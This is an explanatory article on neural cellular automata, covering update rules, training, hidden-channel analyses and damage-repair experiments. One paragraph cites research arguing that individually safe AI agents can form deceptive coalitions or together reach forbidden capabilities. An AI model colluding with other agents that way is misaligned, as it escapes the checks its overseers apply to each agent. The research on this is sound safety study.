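# Reading a Local Update Rule and Predicting What the Collective Does

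## Cellular automata, learned rules and three meanings of checking the parts

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule, using only information from nearby cells. The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first one while working on self-reproducing machines, and scientists have since used them to model fluids, cities and living tissue. In a neural cellular automaton (NCA), the rule is a small trained neural network. NCAs can grow a picture from a single cell, rebuild it after damage or sort handwritten digits, although no part of the rule refers explicitly to pictures or digits. Researchers have tried to read such rules, to rewrite them in forms that people can follow, and to predict or prove what many cells running them will do. All of these efforts face the question of when checking the parts of a collective amounts to checking the collective.

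The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* lists four ingredients of a cellular automaton: a lattice of identical cells, a finite set of states, a neighbourhood (the nearby cells that each cell reads) and a function, the update rule, that turns the states in the neighbourhood into the cell's next state. Usually all cells apply the rule at the same moment. Applying it repeatedly from a starting grid produces a sequence of grids, called a run.

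### Two rules written by hand

The cells of rule 90 sit in a row, each either on (1) or off (0). The rule lists a cell's next value for each combination of values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. There are eight combinations, so the whole rule fits in eight lines.

| Left neighbour | Cell | Right neighbour | Cell at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
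| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed the 256 rules of this form in the 1980s, named each one by reading the last column of its table as a binary number. Here the column is 01011010, which is 90 in decimal, so the rule is called Rule 90. The cell's own state makes no difference. Its next state is "left neighbour XOR right neighbour", where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as a classroom fashion in which a student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her has a hat on now.

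Switch on a single cell in an empty row, write each new row under the last, and a figure of triangles nested inside triangles appears. The number of live cells per row goes 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8. Nothing in the eight lines mentions triangles or powers of two. (Rule 90 also happens to permit a shortcut to distant rows, which most rules of interest lack.)

The Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970, runs on a two-dimensional grid, and each cell's next state depends on the 3×3 block centred on it. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Nine binary cells make 512 possible blocks, so a full table would have 512 lines. Only the centre cell and the number of live neighbours matter, so 18 cases cover all of them.

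The Game of Life is the standard case of what Epstein, a modeller of societies quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge". In a horizontal row of three live cells, each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it becomes a row again. Five cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which reproduces its shape every four steps, slightly displaced, and so travels across the grid. Other arrangements absorb gliders or act as logic gates.

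### One update of a neural cellular automaton

You can find the pattern a rule produces by running it for long enough. Finding a rule that produces a wanted pattern is harder, because there are 2^512, or about 10^154, two-state rules on a 3×3 block, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the states and neighbours allowed, as the review *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) points out. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) replaced the rule table with a neural network and used gradient descent to find the weights. Gradient descent needs smooth changes, so the cells hold real numbers instead of the 0s and 1s used in Life. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained eight networks of the same design to grow a lizard emoji and reported the network's dimensions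 in full.

Each cell stores 16 numbers, called channels. Four are visible: red, green, blue and alpha (opacity), which also marks which cells belong to the living pattern. The other 12 are hidden, and the rule can use them freely because the training target does not constrain them.

An update begins with what the designers call perception, in which three fixed filters pass over each of the 16 channels. The identity filter copies the cell's own value. The horizontal Sobel filter subtracts the left column of the 3×3 block from the right column, with the middle row counting double, to estimate how steeply the channel rises from left to right. The vertical Sobel filter does the same from top to bottom. The filters return 48 numbers in total, while the block holds 144, so perception discards much of the information. For instance, if the left and right neighbours both rise by the same amount, the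 filters return the same numbers as before.

The 48 numbers then enter a two-layer network, which is the same in every cell. The first layer has 128 units, each of which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and the second has 16 units, one per channel. The network therefore has 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, which the literature reports as "about 8,000 parameters". Its output is a residual update, a positive or negative change that is added to the current state. Because the last layer's weights start at zero, an untrained NCA leaves every cell's state unchanged.

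Next comes the update mask, a random choice, at each step, of which cells apply their update. Mordvintsev and colleagues gave each cell a probability of 0.5, on the ground that a self-organising system should not depend on a global clock. In symbols, the step for cell $i$ is

$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + m_i(t)\, f_\theta(p_i(t)),$$

where $s_i$ is the list of 16 numbers, $p_i$ the 48 perceived numbers, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 at random.

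The last step, the alive test, sets all 16 channels of a cell to zero if no cell in the 3×3 block centred on it has an alpha above 0.1. Empty space therefore cannot store anything, and the pattern can only spread outward from cells that are already alive. A signal travels at most a cell or two per step, so any signal that coordinates the two ends of a lizard 40 cells across has to pass through many cells in between.

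### Training, and what it leaves open

A training run starts from a seed, which is one cell in the middle of an empty grid with its colours at 0 and its alpha and hidden channels at 1. The program applies the rule for a random number of steps, between 64 and 96 in the set-up of Masumori and colleagues. The loss is the mean squared difference between the result and the target picture over the four visible channels. Backpropagation then works back through all the steps to compute how each weight affects the loss, and the program adjusts the weights, which every cell shares.

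In their first experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues did only this, then ran the trained rules for more steps than they had used in training. Some patterns died out, some grew without stopping and some stayed almost stable. The loss depended only on how closely the pattern matched a lizard at one moment, so training did not constrain what happened afterward.

Their remedy was a pool of 1,024 grid states, initially all seeds. Each training step draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst state in the batch with a fresh seed, runs the rule, adjusts the weights and puts the resulting grids back. The rule thus trains on its own earlier results, including half-grown and malformed ones, and learns to bring them back to the target. The aim is to make the picture an attractor, a state to which runs return after a disturbance. To strengthen repair, the team also erased a random circle from the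 three best states in each batch of eight before running the rule. Rules trained this way recovered better, even from rectangular cuts, which were not used in training. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) later reported that generated pool states help the rule keep the pattern, while explicit damage helps it learn to repair the pattern.

The loss depends directly only on colour and alpha, so training changes the weights that write to the hidden channels only insofar as those channels later affect colour or alpha. The rule still needs the hidden channels, and Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine in *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* that without hidden variables "it just doesn't work". The same filters apply to every channel and the seed sets every hidden channel to 1, so swapping two hidden channels and rearranging the weights to match gives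 a rule that produces the identical picture at every step. The twelve hidden channels can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. A finding about "channel 9" in one trained network therefore can't be carried over to another network by channel number alone, and nothing in training favours a hidden code that a person could read.

### Checking a step, predicting a run, giving a guarantee

Claims to understand or predict an automaton cover three different tasks, and success at one of them can leave the others untouched.

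A one-step check tests whether a rule gives the right next state for a neighbourhood. For Life, the check can cover every case because there are only 512 neighbourhoods. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) set the 25 weights of a convolutional network by hand so that it computes one step of Life exactly. Later researchers trained a circuit of logic gates to compute Life. Models that take in a whole board at once are harder to check, so their makers test them on samples. Among the results collected in *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), LifeGPT, a transformer trained on 10,000 random boards of 32×32 cells, predicted the next board perfectly for 109 of 110 held-out boards, and AutomataGPT reached 98.5% one-step accuracy on rules absent from its training. Even small error rates add up over a run. A model that got each step right with probability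 109/110, independently of the others, would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 40% of the time.

Predicting a run means saying what the grid will look like at step $t$ from a given start. Anyone with the exact rule can do this by simulation, which takes $t$ updates of every cell. Springer and Kenyon's model also grows with the number of steps: to predict $n$ steps of Life, they stack $n$ copies of the network, for a total of $23n + 2$ weights. Prediction in a stronger sense would take less work than simulation. For an NCA, the start alone does not determine the run, because the update mask draws new random numbers at every step, so a prediction has to specify the draws or give probabilities.

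A guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every start in a stated class, including those nobody has tried. For the lizard, it might be a proof that from any state that differs from the finished lizard by one erased circle, the visible channels return to within a given error of the target and stay there, with a given probability over the masks. No number of successful runs can prove this. Mordvintsev and colleagues damaged three trained models in five ways each, fifteen runs in all, and the models responded differently. Theorems about simplified systems are not enough by themselves either. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* derives an exact criterion for how random masks affect stability, but the criterion covers only a fixed linear rule with one number per cell and, according to the paper, does not predict the failures of the nonlinear NCA.

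### What "verifying the parts" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings.

In the weakest sense of checking the parts, each member passes its tests alone. The Game of Life shows how little this can establish. A live cell with no live neighbours always dies, so a tester who examined cells in isolation would record consistent behaviour but never see one survive. Gliders and oscillators depend on the lines of the rule table that apply when live neighbours are present.

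A stricter reading requires the shared rule to be known and to be correct for every neighbourhood. Anyone with Life's 512-line rule table meets this requirement and can simulate any finite run without error, but cannot tell by inspecting the table whether a given pattern will ever die out. For a trained NCA, it is already unclear what "correct for every neighbourhood" means. The weights are fully available, so the rule is known in one sense, but the designer specified only a finished picture and never said what a cell at the edge of a half-grown leg should do next. A table could not settle this either, because each neighbourhood consists of 144 real numbers.

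In the strongest sense, checking the parts means proving a property of the rule from which the collective property follows. In Rule 90, for example, if the ends of the row are joined into a ring, each cell's state enters exactly two XORs, the ones that update its left and right neighbours. The sum of the new states therefore has the same parity as twice the sum of the old states, which is even. This means the number of live cells is even after every step, for any starting state and any ring size. The argument uses one local fact about the rule and no simulation. Here, verifying the rule also verifies the collective, but only for the property proved, since an even count does not show where the live cells are.

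People who build groups of AI agents face the same question, since developers mostly evaluate one model at a time. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that agents which each behave well alone can still take part in a cascade of false beliefs or a deceptive coalition. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately minimal formal example in which two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it by combining their abilities. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also argue that agents provably safe on their own can be unsafe in a group. All three papers challenge the inference that a group is safe because each agent passed its tests alone. Cellular automata let researchers study the stricter meanings of checking the parts as well, because every cell runs the same rule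 and the experimenter can inspect all of it.

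## What the hidden channels of trained automata contain

An experimenter can record every number in a trained automaton at every step, which comes to more than ten million numbers for 128 steps of a 72×72 grid with 16 channels. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the hidden channels could be interpreted as chemical concentrations or electric potentials that cells use to coordinate growth. But training does not specify what the channels represent, so researchers have to look for structure in the recordings.

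Some early experiments showed that the hidden channels carry information, but not which channel carries what. Greydanus (2022), in *Studying Growth with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained an NCA to add chambers to a picture of a nautilus shell at any size and rotation. The set-up froze all channels in the oldest part of the shell and only the colours in the next part, from which new cells grew outward. The cells need to agree on the shell's scale and orientation to build a chamber that fits. Since the colours of the existing shell could not change, any message that crossed it had to travel through the hidden channels. In another experiment, one set of weights grew a rose, a marigold or a crocus, depending on the numbers stored in the seed cell.

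Greydanus also grew a newt, copied a patch containing the light upper part of its eye onto its belly, and froze the patch. Within 25 steps, the belly cells below it had formed a dark strip that completed the eye. Greydanus compares the rule to an if-then statement in which a cell below light eye tissue should become dark eye tissue. But the copied patch included hidden channels as well as colours, so the experiment doesn't show which the belly cells responded to.

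*Learning About Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Catrina, Catrina and colleagues, 2024) compared several perception filters, training with and without a pool, and targets with different symmetry, orientation and colours. These comparisons show what influences growth, but not what each hidden channel contains.

### Forty-eight automata recorded from the seed cell

Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, cite both studies as earlier visualization or ablation work (ablation means removing or disabling a component to see what changes). They set out to trace all of development, from seed cell to finished picture. They trained 48 models, eight for each combination of three emoji targets (a lizard, a smiley and a spider web) and two update rates. The rate of 0.5 is the usual random mask, and at 1.0 every cell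 updates at every step. The eight models in each group differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

The simplest measurement is the error, calculated as in training but at every step of growth. It fell steadily for the lizards at both rates and for the smileys at 0.5. For the smileys at 1.0, it rose above its initial value around steps 10 to 15, then dropped sharply. The spider webs at 1.0 came closest to the target around steps 35 to 40 and then drifted slightly away from it. For the spider webs at 0.5, the error stayed on an uneven plateau until about step 30.

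Sato and colleagues conclude that development is a reorganization of transient states rather than incremental refinement. That seems too strong for all 48 models, given that the error fell steadily in half of the combinations. A temporary rise can also have a simple cause. If the target value in some channel is 0.2, an empty cell contributes a squared error of 0.04, while a newly grown cell with a value of 0.9 contributes 0.49. The spread of cell states across the 16 channels also peaks early, around steps 5 to 15, and Sato and colleagues suggest that both peaks reflect the same process. But the spread also peaked for the lizards, whose error never rose.

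They also estimated how many independent ways the cells differ from one another. If points lie along a line, the number of points within a distance $r$ of any one of them grows in proportion to $r$. On a surface it grows with $r^2$, and in $m$ dimensions with $r^m$. An estimator devised by Levina and Bickel works backwards from the distances to a point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

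where $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour. Sato and colleagues set $k$ to 15 and first scaled each cell's 16 numbers to a vector of length 1. The estimate began at about 2 to 3 and settled between 3 and 6 by around step 100. Random vectors gave about 12. (Their true dimension is 15, since the scaling removes one of the 16, so the estimator reads low when there are many dimensions.)

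Cell states with an estimated dimension of 3 to 6 can still depend on more than six channels, just as a helix is a one-dimensional curve but takes three coordinates to draw. A smooth pattern may be a more informative comparison than random vectors. The cells sit on a flat grid, so if their states varied smoothly with position, two coordinates would determine a cell's state and the dimension would be at most 2. The trained automata look fairly complex by that standard, though sharp edges in the picture and the random update mask could both raise the estimate.

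To look for cell types, Sato and colleagues pooled the living cells from all steps of a run and linked two cells if the cosine distance between their states was at most a threshold $\epsilon$. This distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it depends only on their directions. It is 0 for lists that point the same way, 1 for lists at right angles and 2 for opposite lists. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into communities with many links inside them and few between them, and the researchers treated each community as a cell type.

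With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, a lizard began with a few types. Around step 32 the types matched the body, limbs, head and tail, and these regions later split into smaller ones that lasted for the rest of the run. In the smiley, the types matched the skin, eyes and mouth. If these types follow rules of their own, they might serve as larger units for predicting a run.

The number of types depends heavily on the threshold, falling from more than 1,500 at 0.005 to fewer than 50 at 0.2. Sato and colleagues also found that states change smoothly from step to step, so some boundaries between types may divide a continuum. Each cell's state also includes its colour, and since the smiley's skin is yellow and its eyes are dark, colour alone might separate them. Repeating the analysis with only the 12 hidden channels would show how much of the division comes from the hidden state.

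### Channel groups differ between training seeds

The most important measurement for reading a single channel compares channels instead of cells. At steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, Sato and colleagues listed each channel's values over the living cells. They then calculated the cosine distance between every pair of the 16 lists and arranged the results in a matrix, with similar channels next to each other.

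Up to step 4, the matrices were largely uniform, partly because the pattern starts as one cell. A single cell gives each channel one number, and any two positive numbers have a cosine distance of 0. Between steps 8 and 16, blocks appeared in the matrices, which are groups of channels with similar maps, roughly at right angles to the maps in other groups. The blocks formed while the error was falling fastest and stabilized around steps 32 to 64.

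Two models trained on the same image at the same update rate, but with different training seeds, could differ in how many groups of channels they had and which channels belonged together. Sato and colleagues illustrate this with two lizard models but do not measure the variation across all 48 models.

Some of this variation arises because the hidden channels can be in any order. Reordering cannot change the number of groups, so the models must also differ in some other way. They may still grow the lizard by the same method, because a network can also mix its channels. Suppose one network stores the values $a$ and $b$ in two hidden channels, and a second network stores $2a - b$ and $b$ instead. The second network's first layer can recover $a$ by averaging the two stored values, because the perception filters only add and subtract values within a channel. Its last layer can write its updates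 in the new form. The seed cell needs no change, because $2a - b$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Given the same update masks, the two networks would produce the same picture at every step. Yet if the maps of $a$ and $b$ were equally large and had a cosine distance of 1, the maps of $2a - b$ and $b$ would have a distance of about 1.45.

A channel's map therefore depends partly on how a network happens to divide its information among channels, so matching the channels of two networks by their maps, instead of by number, can also fail, even if both networks grow the lizard in the same way. Within one network, the meaningful quantity might be a combination of several channels. The dimension of the cloud of cell states is a safer basis for comparing networks, because mixing the channels stretches the cloud without changing its dimension.

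### Five hidden channels in a digit classifier

In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) studied an NCA with few enough hidden channels to examine one by one. It has about 9,800 parameters and classifies MNIST handwritten digits on a 28×28 grid. One channel holds the image, ten readout channels hold each cell's vote for the digits 0 to 9, and five channels are hidden.

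Their first measure, spatial variance, expresses how unevenly a channel's values are spread over the grid. For the map of one channel in one image, it is the ordinary variance

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(x_p-\bar x\right)^2,$$

where $x_p$ is the value in cell $p$, $\bar x$ is the average over the grid and $n$ is the number of cells, here 784. At each step they averaged $v$ over a batch of images, once for the hidden channels and once for the readout channels. In the hidden channels the variance rose quickly and levelled off, while in the readout channels it stayed near zero. Guichard and Nichele interpret this as a division of labour in which the hidden channels absorb the complexity of the shape, so that the readout channels can agree on an answer. The low variance of the readout is unsurprising, since training rewards the cells for agreeing. The high variance of the hidden channels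 shows that their maps are uneven, but a map of random noise would be uneven too.

The second measure is the cosine similarity between the maps of each pair of hidden channels. The average over all ten pairs of the five channels settled near zero. Guichard and Nichele conclude that the network eliminates redundancy and that its channels adopt "highly specialized, non-overlapping algorithmic roles".

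This conclusion does not follow from the average, because positive and negative similarities cancel. Suppose three channels hold the same map, a fourth holds its negative and the fifth holds a map at right angles to the others. Three pairs then have a similarity of 1, three have −1 and four have 0. The average is zero, although four of the five channels carry the same pattern.

Even if every pair had a similarity of zero, the channels could still be redundant. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0, but each number in the second list is 7 minus three times the number in the first, so anyone who knows one list can work out the other. Near-zero values also arise without learning. Two 28×28 maps filled with independent random numbers that average zero will usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The result therefore doesn't establish that the maps are uncorrelated, and it would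 take stronger evidence to show that a channel has a role, meaning that it does something for the classification.

The transfer experiments provide better evidence that the hidden channels contain useful information. Guichard and Nichele ran a trained "teacher" NCA on an image, copied its five hidden channels into a "student" at the student's first step, and trained the student to classify the image. The student had its own weights and was trained on between 1 and 100 labelled examples of each digit. Without a teacher, the NCA needed about four examples per digit to reach 80% accuracy, while the other models of the same size needed ten or eleven. When the teacher's channels were copied only during the first half of training, the student needed between three and four. When they were copied throughout training and testing, the student far outperformed every other model.

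In that last condition, the teacher has trained on the entire MNIST training set and processes each test image before the student does, so the comparison with unaided models is uneven. Still, the experiment shows that one network can use information from another network's hidden channels. That information might simply be the teacher's answer. A teacher that has recognized a 7 could hold a code for "7" in its hidden channels, and the student would then only have to learn ten codes.

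Guichard and Nichele addressed this possibility by training a teacher only on the digits 0 to 5. Its hidden channels still helped a student learn all ten digits from few examples, so Guichard and Nichele conclude that the channels capture general features of shape instead of templates for particular digits. Their channel maps for a full-size 4 and a half-size 4 look similar, with one channel picking out edges and another the places where strokes cross.

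The experiment makes a pure answer code unlikely, since this teacher never learned an answer for 6, 7, 8 or 9. But templates could also help with new digits. If a 9 consistently produced a weak version of the teacher's code for 4, a student could learn to use that as a clue. The reported accuracy covers all ten digits, and 0 to 5 make up about 60% of the test images, so a separate score for the unseen digits would be more informative. A comparison with a teacher that has random weights would also be useful, because even an untrained network can turn an image into features that a trained one can use.

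### An atlas of 46 channels

In *MetaLearnNCA*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) later published maps of all the internal channels of a larger system, which learns new characters from a few examples. The system consists of two NCAs. One classifies images. The other receives the classifier's errors on the labelled examples and writes 24 "program" channels, which the classifier can read but not change. The classifier also has 22 "reasoning" channels for its own use, so there are 46 maps in total.

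Guichard and Nichele describe the reasoning channels as chaotic. They label program channel 5 "spot attention" and associate channels 13 and 21 with positive and negative shape matching. These labels come from looking at the maps for one dataset.

Another test gives a reason for caution about such labels. Guichard and Nichele kept the weights fixed and let the system adapt to handwritten digits twice, with different examples, initial noise and update masks each time. The two sets of program maps differed by 0.20 on average and by as much as 1.2 in places, yet the accuracies were 91.92% and 91.93%. The contents of a program channel can therefore vary between runs of one trained network, as well as between networks trained from different seeds.

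They also disrupted channels one at a time. Setting a program channel to zero reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, from 97%. Adding random noise to a reasoning channel left accuracy above 94% in most cases, compared with 98% with all channels intact. *MetaLearnNCA* describes the program channels as redundant, which fits poorly with the non-overlapping roles they inferred for the earlier five-channel classifier. The two architectures differ, so both descriptions could be right, but only the claim of redundancy is based on disrupting channels.

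### From a recording to a cause

Recordings can show where and when a signal appears and which signals vary together, but researchers have to change something to find out whether one signal produces another. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) did this in *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* after noticing that their classifier's cells tended to reach agreement and then lose it. The share of images on which all cells gave the same label peaked at 77.9% after 80 steps and fell to 66.2% by step 200.

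Recordings of the classifier showed that its internal states kept growing while the updates stayed roughly constant. The researchers suspected the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger outputs after the answer is already right. The recordings also fit other explanations, such as continuing disagreement between cells making the states grow. So the researchers trained the classifier with a squared-error loss, whose targets are fixed at 0 and 1. The states stabilized, the updates shrank to small values, and agreement at step 200 rose to 85.2%. This supports their suspicion, but a new loss changes the training of the whole network, so the result does not isolate the size of the states as the cause.

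Sato and colleagues leave such interventions on their transient cell types to future work. Claims about the function of hidden channels need the same kind of evidence. One such claim, from *Investigating dynamics of Neural Cellular Automata applied to image data* (2025), is that NCAs use them to generalize to novel behaviour. Interventions can also test whether the fluctuations that persist in a finished pattern help it repair itself.

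Recordings are also limited to the starting points someone has tried. Sato and colleagues analysed only runs that begin with a single seed cell and use the random-number seed from training. The 3 to 6 dimensions describe the states that cells pass through during undisturbed growth, and a damaged lizard, or two lizards growing into each other, might produce states outside that set. Randazzo and colleagues tested some unfamiliar starts by joining two digits into one shape. When they joined a 3 and a 5, the label 3 tended to dominate. When they joined a 6 and a 9, the cells' labels oscillated and the 6 came out as a 4. Recordings of the classifier settling on ordinary digits would not have revealed this last result.

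## What happens when cells, updates and weights are altered

Masumori and colleagues' lizards looked finished after about 50 steps, but the numbers in their cells kept changing. The team typically ran its eight models, all trained with erased circles, for 1,000 steps and then measured how much each cell's state changed from one step to the next. The average change across the roughly 500 living cells was about 0.0001, too small to see on a screen with 256 levels of brightness, which can't show differences smaller than about 0.004. The changes in the ten most active cells were about a hundred times larger.

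To test whether the random update mask causes the fluctuations, the team varied the update rate from 0.1 to 1.0. Training was unstable at 0.1. At all the other rates the fluctuations were of similar size, even at 1.0, where no randomness remains, so the learned rule itself must produce them. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, reached the same conclusion with three models trained and run without a mask. In one of them, the picture matched the target by step 60, but the full state kept drifting until about step 1,000. All three ended in small oscillations instead of a fixed state.

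Masumori's team relates the fluctuations to "homeochaos", a proposal that weak chaos can keep a complex system stable. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two states grow. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the rate, and is positive when the differences grow and negative when they shrink. Kvalsund and Stovold estimated it at 0.0, −0.005 and −0.009 in their three models, which gives no sign of chaos. In three of the ten damage-trained models in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, a tiny disturbance grew over the next 64 steps, by a factor of about 19 in the most extreme case, yet all ten models still held their picture at step 4,096. A finished pattern can evidently amplify small disturbances for a while and keep its shape, but this doesn't establish whether the fluctuations help with repair.

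### Damaging one cell at a time

The lizard's most active cells were clustered in a few small regions, usually near its edges and protrusions, and at similar places in all 16 channels. Masumori and colleagues call these regions fluctuation cores. To test whether these were also the lizard's weak points, the team disturbed each cell separately and measured the colour error that remained nearby after recovery.

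This error had a correlation of 0.325 with how much the cell normally fluctuated and 0.639 with the magnitude of its state, a vector of 16 numbers. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each quantity accounts for by itself, about 11% and 41%. The team concludes that the cores mainly coordinate the tissue and are not structural weak points. The low correlation with fluctuation is evidence for the second claim but not the first.

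The higher correlation may also come from differences in how much each cell was changed. In the larger wounds, the team set all 16 channels to zero. If they did the same to single cells, each cell's state changed by its own magnitude, so the cells with the largest states changed the most. Changing every cell by the same amount would show whether large states are fragile in themselves.

### Blocking small updates away from a wound

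For the main intervention, the team erased a circle of radius 5 and drew a second circle of radius $r$ around the same centre. Inside the second circle, cells updated as usual. Outside it, a cell could apply an update only if the average size of the change over its 16 channels was more than 0.01. This threshold was meant to stop the resting fluctuations while letting larger repair signals through. The team tried values of $r$ from 5 to 20, with ten trials on each of the eight models and an update rate of 0.8. They measured the colour error left in the wound.

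The error stayed high when the circle of normal updating was small. Repair was significantly worse with blocking than without it at radii up to 13, but not at 14. A circle of radius 14 contains about 74% of the living cells, so Masumori and colleagues conclude that effective repair depends on small updates across most of the lizard.

In their recordings, cells far from a wound also departed from their resting states. Some cells at middle distances departed furthest only after a delay, which suggests that they were taking part in the recovery rather than just being hit by the first disturbance. The state of the whole lizard took hundreds of steps to drift back toward the region it had occupied before the wound.

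The 74% figure is imprecise. With eight models, the statistical test could easily miss a small impairment, so finding no significant difference at radius 14 doesn't show that the remaining 26% of cells are unnecessary. The team also placed the wounds at a fixed position in the body, and a circle of the same radius around the tip of the tail would contain a much smaller share of the lizard.

The threshold also freezes practically all healthy tissue outside the circle until something pushes a cell hard enough. A cell's whole change, measured as the length of a vector of 16 numbers, is about 0.0001 in a resting cell and about 0.01 in the most active cells. Even a change of 0.01 averages at most 0.0025 per channel, and the threshold is four times that.

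The threshold can also stop slow repair signals. Suppose a distant cell needs to change by 0.3 and the rule would move it there in steps of 0.01. The threshold blocks the first step. If the cell's neighbours are frozen too, the rule's inputs stay the same, so it computes the same small update at the next step and the threshold blocks it again. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the contribution of spontaneous fluctuations from that of small, directed corrections. The paper's more careful wording, "distributed small-magnitude updates", covers both.

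### Does blocking create states the rule never met in training?

Suppressing small updates very probably puts the rule in conditions outside those of ordinary training. The random mask also blocks updates, but only briefly and regardless of their size. At an update rate of 0.8, a given cell misses ten updates in a row about once in ten million tries. The suppression experiment can hold large areas still for as long as their updates stay small, next to a wound that is actively repairing. Ordinary training would not produce that combination for long, so the rule might respond poorly to it even if the fluctuations had no function.

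Unfamiliar conditions don't always do harm. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* reports that ten models trained with a pool of earlier states and a random mask all held their target for 4,096 steps after the researchers switched the mask off. Removing the alive test from thirty models changed the long-run outcome in only two.

An automaton can also still work when some of its cells update less often. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), the researchers lowered the update probability of "confident" cells in a maze-solving automaton from 0.8 to 0.4. The automaton needed more steps to reach the correct solution but about 30% fewer cell updates in total. When the researchers erased circular patches of the maze, updates concentrated on the damage or on the edge of the unsolved part. Lowering the update probability is a milder change than the one made to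 the lizards, because a confident cell still updates on two steps in five on average, whatever the size of the update.

Repair is the ability most likely to suffer in unfamiliar states. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* scores it as

$$R = 100\,\frac{E_{\text{damaged}} - E_{\text{final}}}{E_{\text{damaged}} - E_{\text{before}}},$$

where each $E$ is the error of the picture at the named moment. Full repair scores 100, no improvement scores 0, and a picture that gets worse after the wound scores below 0. Models trained with damage averaged 85 on a flower and 99 on a heart. Models trained on a pool of earlier states, but without damage, averaged −7 and 4, and models trained only from the seed averaged −46 on both. All thirty had reproduced their target well at step 96. Since repair depends so heavily on the states in training, unfamiliar states remain a serious rival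 explanation for the impaired lizards.

Three controls would help separate the explanations. One would block the same number of updates outside the circle, chosen at random instead of by size. Another would apply the threshold to an unwounded lizard, to see whether the image inside the circle stays intact beside frozen cells. The third would train models with the threshold in place, so that their training includes frozen tissue. Masumori and colleagues report none of these. Their experiment makes it likely that repair needs responsive tissue well beyond the wound, but it doesn't show whether the resting fluctuations themselves contribute to repair.

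The study also tested only one kind of wound, a circle of cells set to zero. In *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), automata trained without damage recovered better from the deletion of a square patch than from noise spread over the whole grid. Kvalsund and Stovold found that a large disturbance could push a model into a second mode, separate from its original attractor, so that it didn't return to its earlier state.

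### Transfer entropy during repair

To follow the response through the tissue, the team used transfer entropy, which measures how much one time series helps to predict another. For two cells $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$TE_{X\to Y} = \sum p(y_{t+1}, y_t, x_t)\,\log \frac{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t, x_t)}{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t)}.$$

The fraction compares two predictions of $Y$'s next value, one from the present values of both cells and one from $Y$'s present value alone. If $X$ makes no difference to the prediction, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Suppose a coin toss sets $X$ at every step and $Y$ copies $X$ one step later. $X$'s present value then determines $Y$'s next value, and $Y$'s present value doesn't help predict it. The transfer entropy is one bit from $X$ to $Y$ and zero from $Y$ to $X$.

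Masumori and colleagues wounded the lizard 100 times, 500 steps apart, and joined the first 20 steps after each wound into 2,000 steps of data. They sorted each channel's values into eight bins and calculated transfer entropy in both directions between neighbouring cells. For each cell, they combined the differences into an arrow that points toward the neighbours the cell helps predict more than they help predict it.

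In the undamaged lizard, the arrows pointed mostly outward from the fluctuation cores. When the lizard was wounded, a ring of high transfer entropy formed around the wound. The arrows pointed toward the wound inside the ring and away from it outside. The team interprets this as local correction combined with a broadcast of the damage to the rest of the body. The same pattern appeared for a butterfly, a fish and a dinosaur.

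The paper warns that the arrows show "directed predictive asymmetries", not direct causal transmission, because neighbouring cells read overlapping blocks and a common cause may drive both cells. If a third cell sends the result of each coin toss to $X$ after one step and to $Y$ after two, $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly without affecting it. The repeated wounds could create a similar effect. When cells follow much the same course after every wound, the value of one cell indicates how many steps have passed since the wound, which helps predict all the others.

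The analysis may also have too little data. Eight bins for each of the three values in the formula make 512 combinations, with about four observations for each. The team found the same pattern of arrows with 4 and 16 bins. The 4-bin result is more reassuring, because 16 bins make 4,096 combinations, more than the number of observations.

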